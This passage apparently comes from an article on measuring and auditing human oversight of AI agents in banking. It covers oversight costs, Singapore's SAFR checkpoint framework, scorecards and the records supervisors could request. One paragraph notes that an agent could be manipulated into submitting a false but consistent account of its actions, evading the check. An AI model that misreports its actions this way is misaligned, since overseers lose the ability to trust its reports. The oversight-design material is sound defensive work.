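McKinsey estimates that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable costs of a banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI developers charge for, account for another 20% to 25%. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the full cost is lower. The estimate comes from the consultancy's work with clients and may not apply to other tasks. For opening new customers' accounts, McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs.

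If oversight is 72% of the variable cost, halving it saves 36%, while halving the price of tokens saves only 10% to 12%. McKinsey therefore recommends redesigning work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. That makes sense if the agent makes fewer errors. But a bank can get the same saving just by reviewing fewer cases. The saving will appear in that month's accounts, while the errors it lets through may take much longer to surface. The bank should measure what its reviewers catch before cutting reviews.

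### Singapore's checkpoint for agents

In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that places a check between each decision an agent makes and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the agent's proposed action comes with a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

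1. The system confirms that the action comes from a registered agent.
2. It retrieves the relevant controls from a rulebook that combines the law, the firm's policies and the customer's instructions.
3. A "disposition engine" applies these controls and denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically or lets it proceed under observation.
4. An audit log, which nobody can alter without leaving evidence, stores the decision.

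*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that determine how strict the engine should be: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly the action could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring connections between computer systems, but he quotes the framework in detail. The framework criticises current escalations, which may be just an e-mail or a dashboard flag, with no deadline or audit record. The framework's own log would include the time taken at each stage, so a firm could calculate most of its intervention times directly.

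An attacker could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but consistent account of its actions, a weakness acknowledged in the framework. To catch this, a firm would need a separate record of what the agent did. Fintech News Singapore reports that firms can either build the check into the agent or use a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's requests to other systems. A gateway seems better suited to providing that record.

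SAFR's main benefit for measurement is a complete denominator. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 payments in a month, and the engine escalates 2,000 to people, who refuse 40. The override rate is 2% of escalated payments but only 0.04% of all proposals. The firm still has to add later outcomes and check a sample of the payments that went through automatically.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much weight SAFR will carry. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2026) says that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't anticipate any. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it anyway, because earlier voluntary frameworks on AI later shaped MAS's discussions with firms. That is a prediction, but the records would be useful even if no inspector asked for them.

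A payment agent's scorecard could draw on such a log:

| Payment agent | Denominator | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments, weighted by risk group | Sampled payments the agent completed | Weekly |
| Payments that should have gone to a person but didn't | Sampled payments made without human approval | Weekly |
| Override rate | Payments escalated to a person | Weekly |
| Reviewers' detection rate | Seeded payment requests that a person should refuse | Monthly |
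| AI monitor's detection rate | Test sequences with known errors | Monthly, and after each significant change |
| Median and slowest intervention time | All faults, with drills listed separately | Quarterly |

### What a supervisor could request

A firm that claims effective oversight should be able to supply records from which someone else could reach the same conclusion. For firms that use agents in regulated work, A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* expects this to include proof that the agents had authority to act and that exceptions reached a person. A supervisor should choose the dates and samples itself, so that the firm can't pick its best month. It could ask for:

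- **All reviewed recommendations from a chosen period**, with the model version, inputs, AI recommendation, final decision and timestamps, so that it can recalculate the override rates and review times
- **Every scoring attempt**, including those that staff abandoned, to find changed inputs that reversed a recommendation
- **A random sample of accepted recommendations**, with what the reviewer saw, for independent experts to judge
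- **Outcomes for every override** old enough to have one, plus a count of those whose outcomes are missing and the method the firm used to estimate them
- **Seeded cases and the reviewers' answers**, including cases where the AI was right, to check that the test wasn't too easy
- **A list of faults and drills**, with the time of each stage from the start of the fault to the moment the intervention took effect
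- **The firm's limits and every change to them**, with dates, reasons and the names of those who approved each change
- **A record of breaches**, showing who acted, what they did and whether the measure then improved
- **Reviewers' caseloads, targets and bonus rules**, to see whether the firm pays them to agree or to hurry
- **Complete action sequences for agent tasks that the supervisor selects**, including tasks that no person reviewed, with a separate system's record of what the agent did
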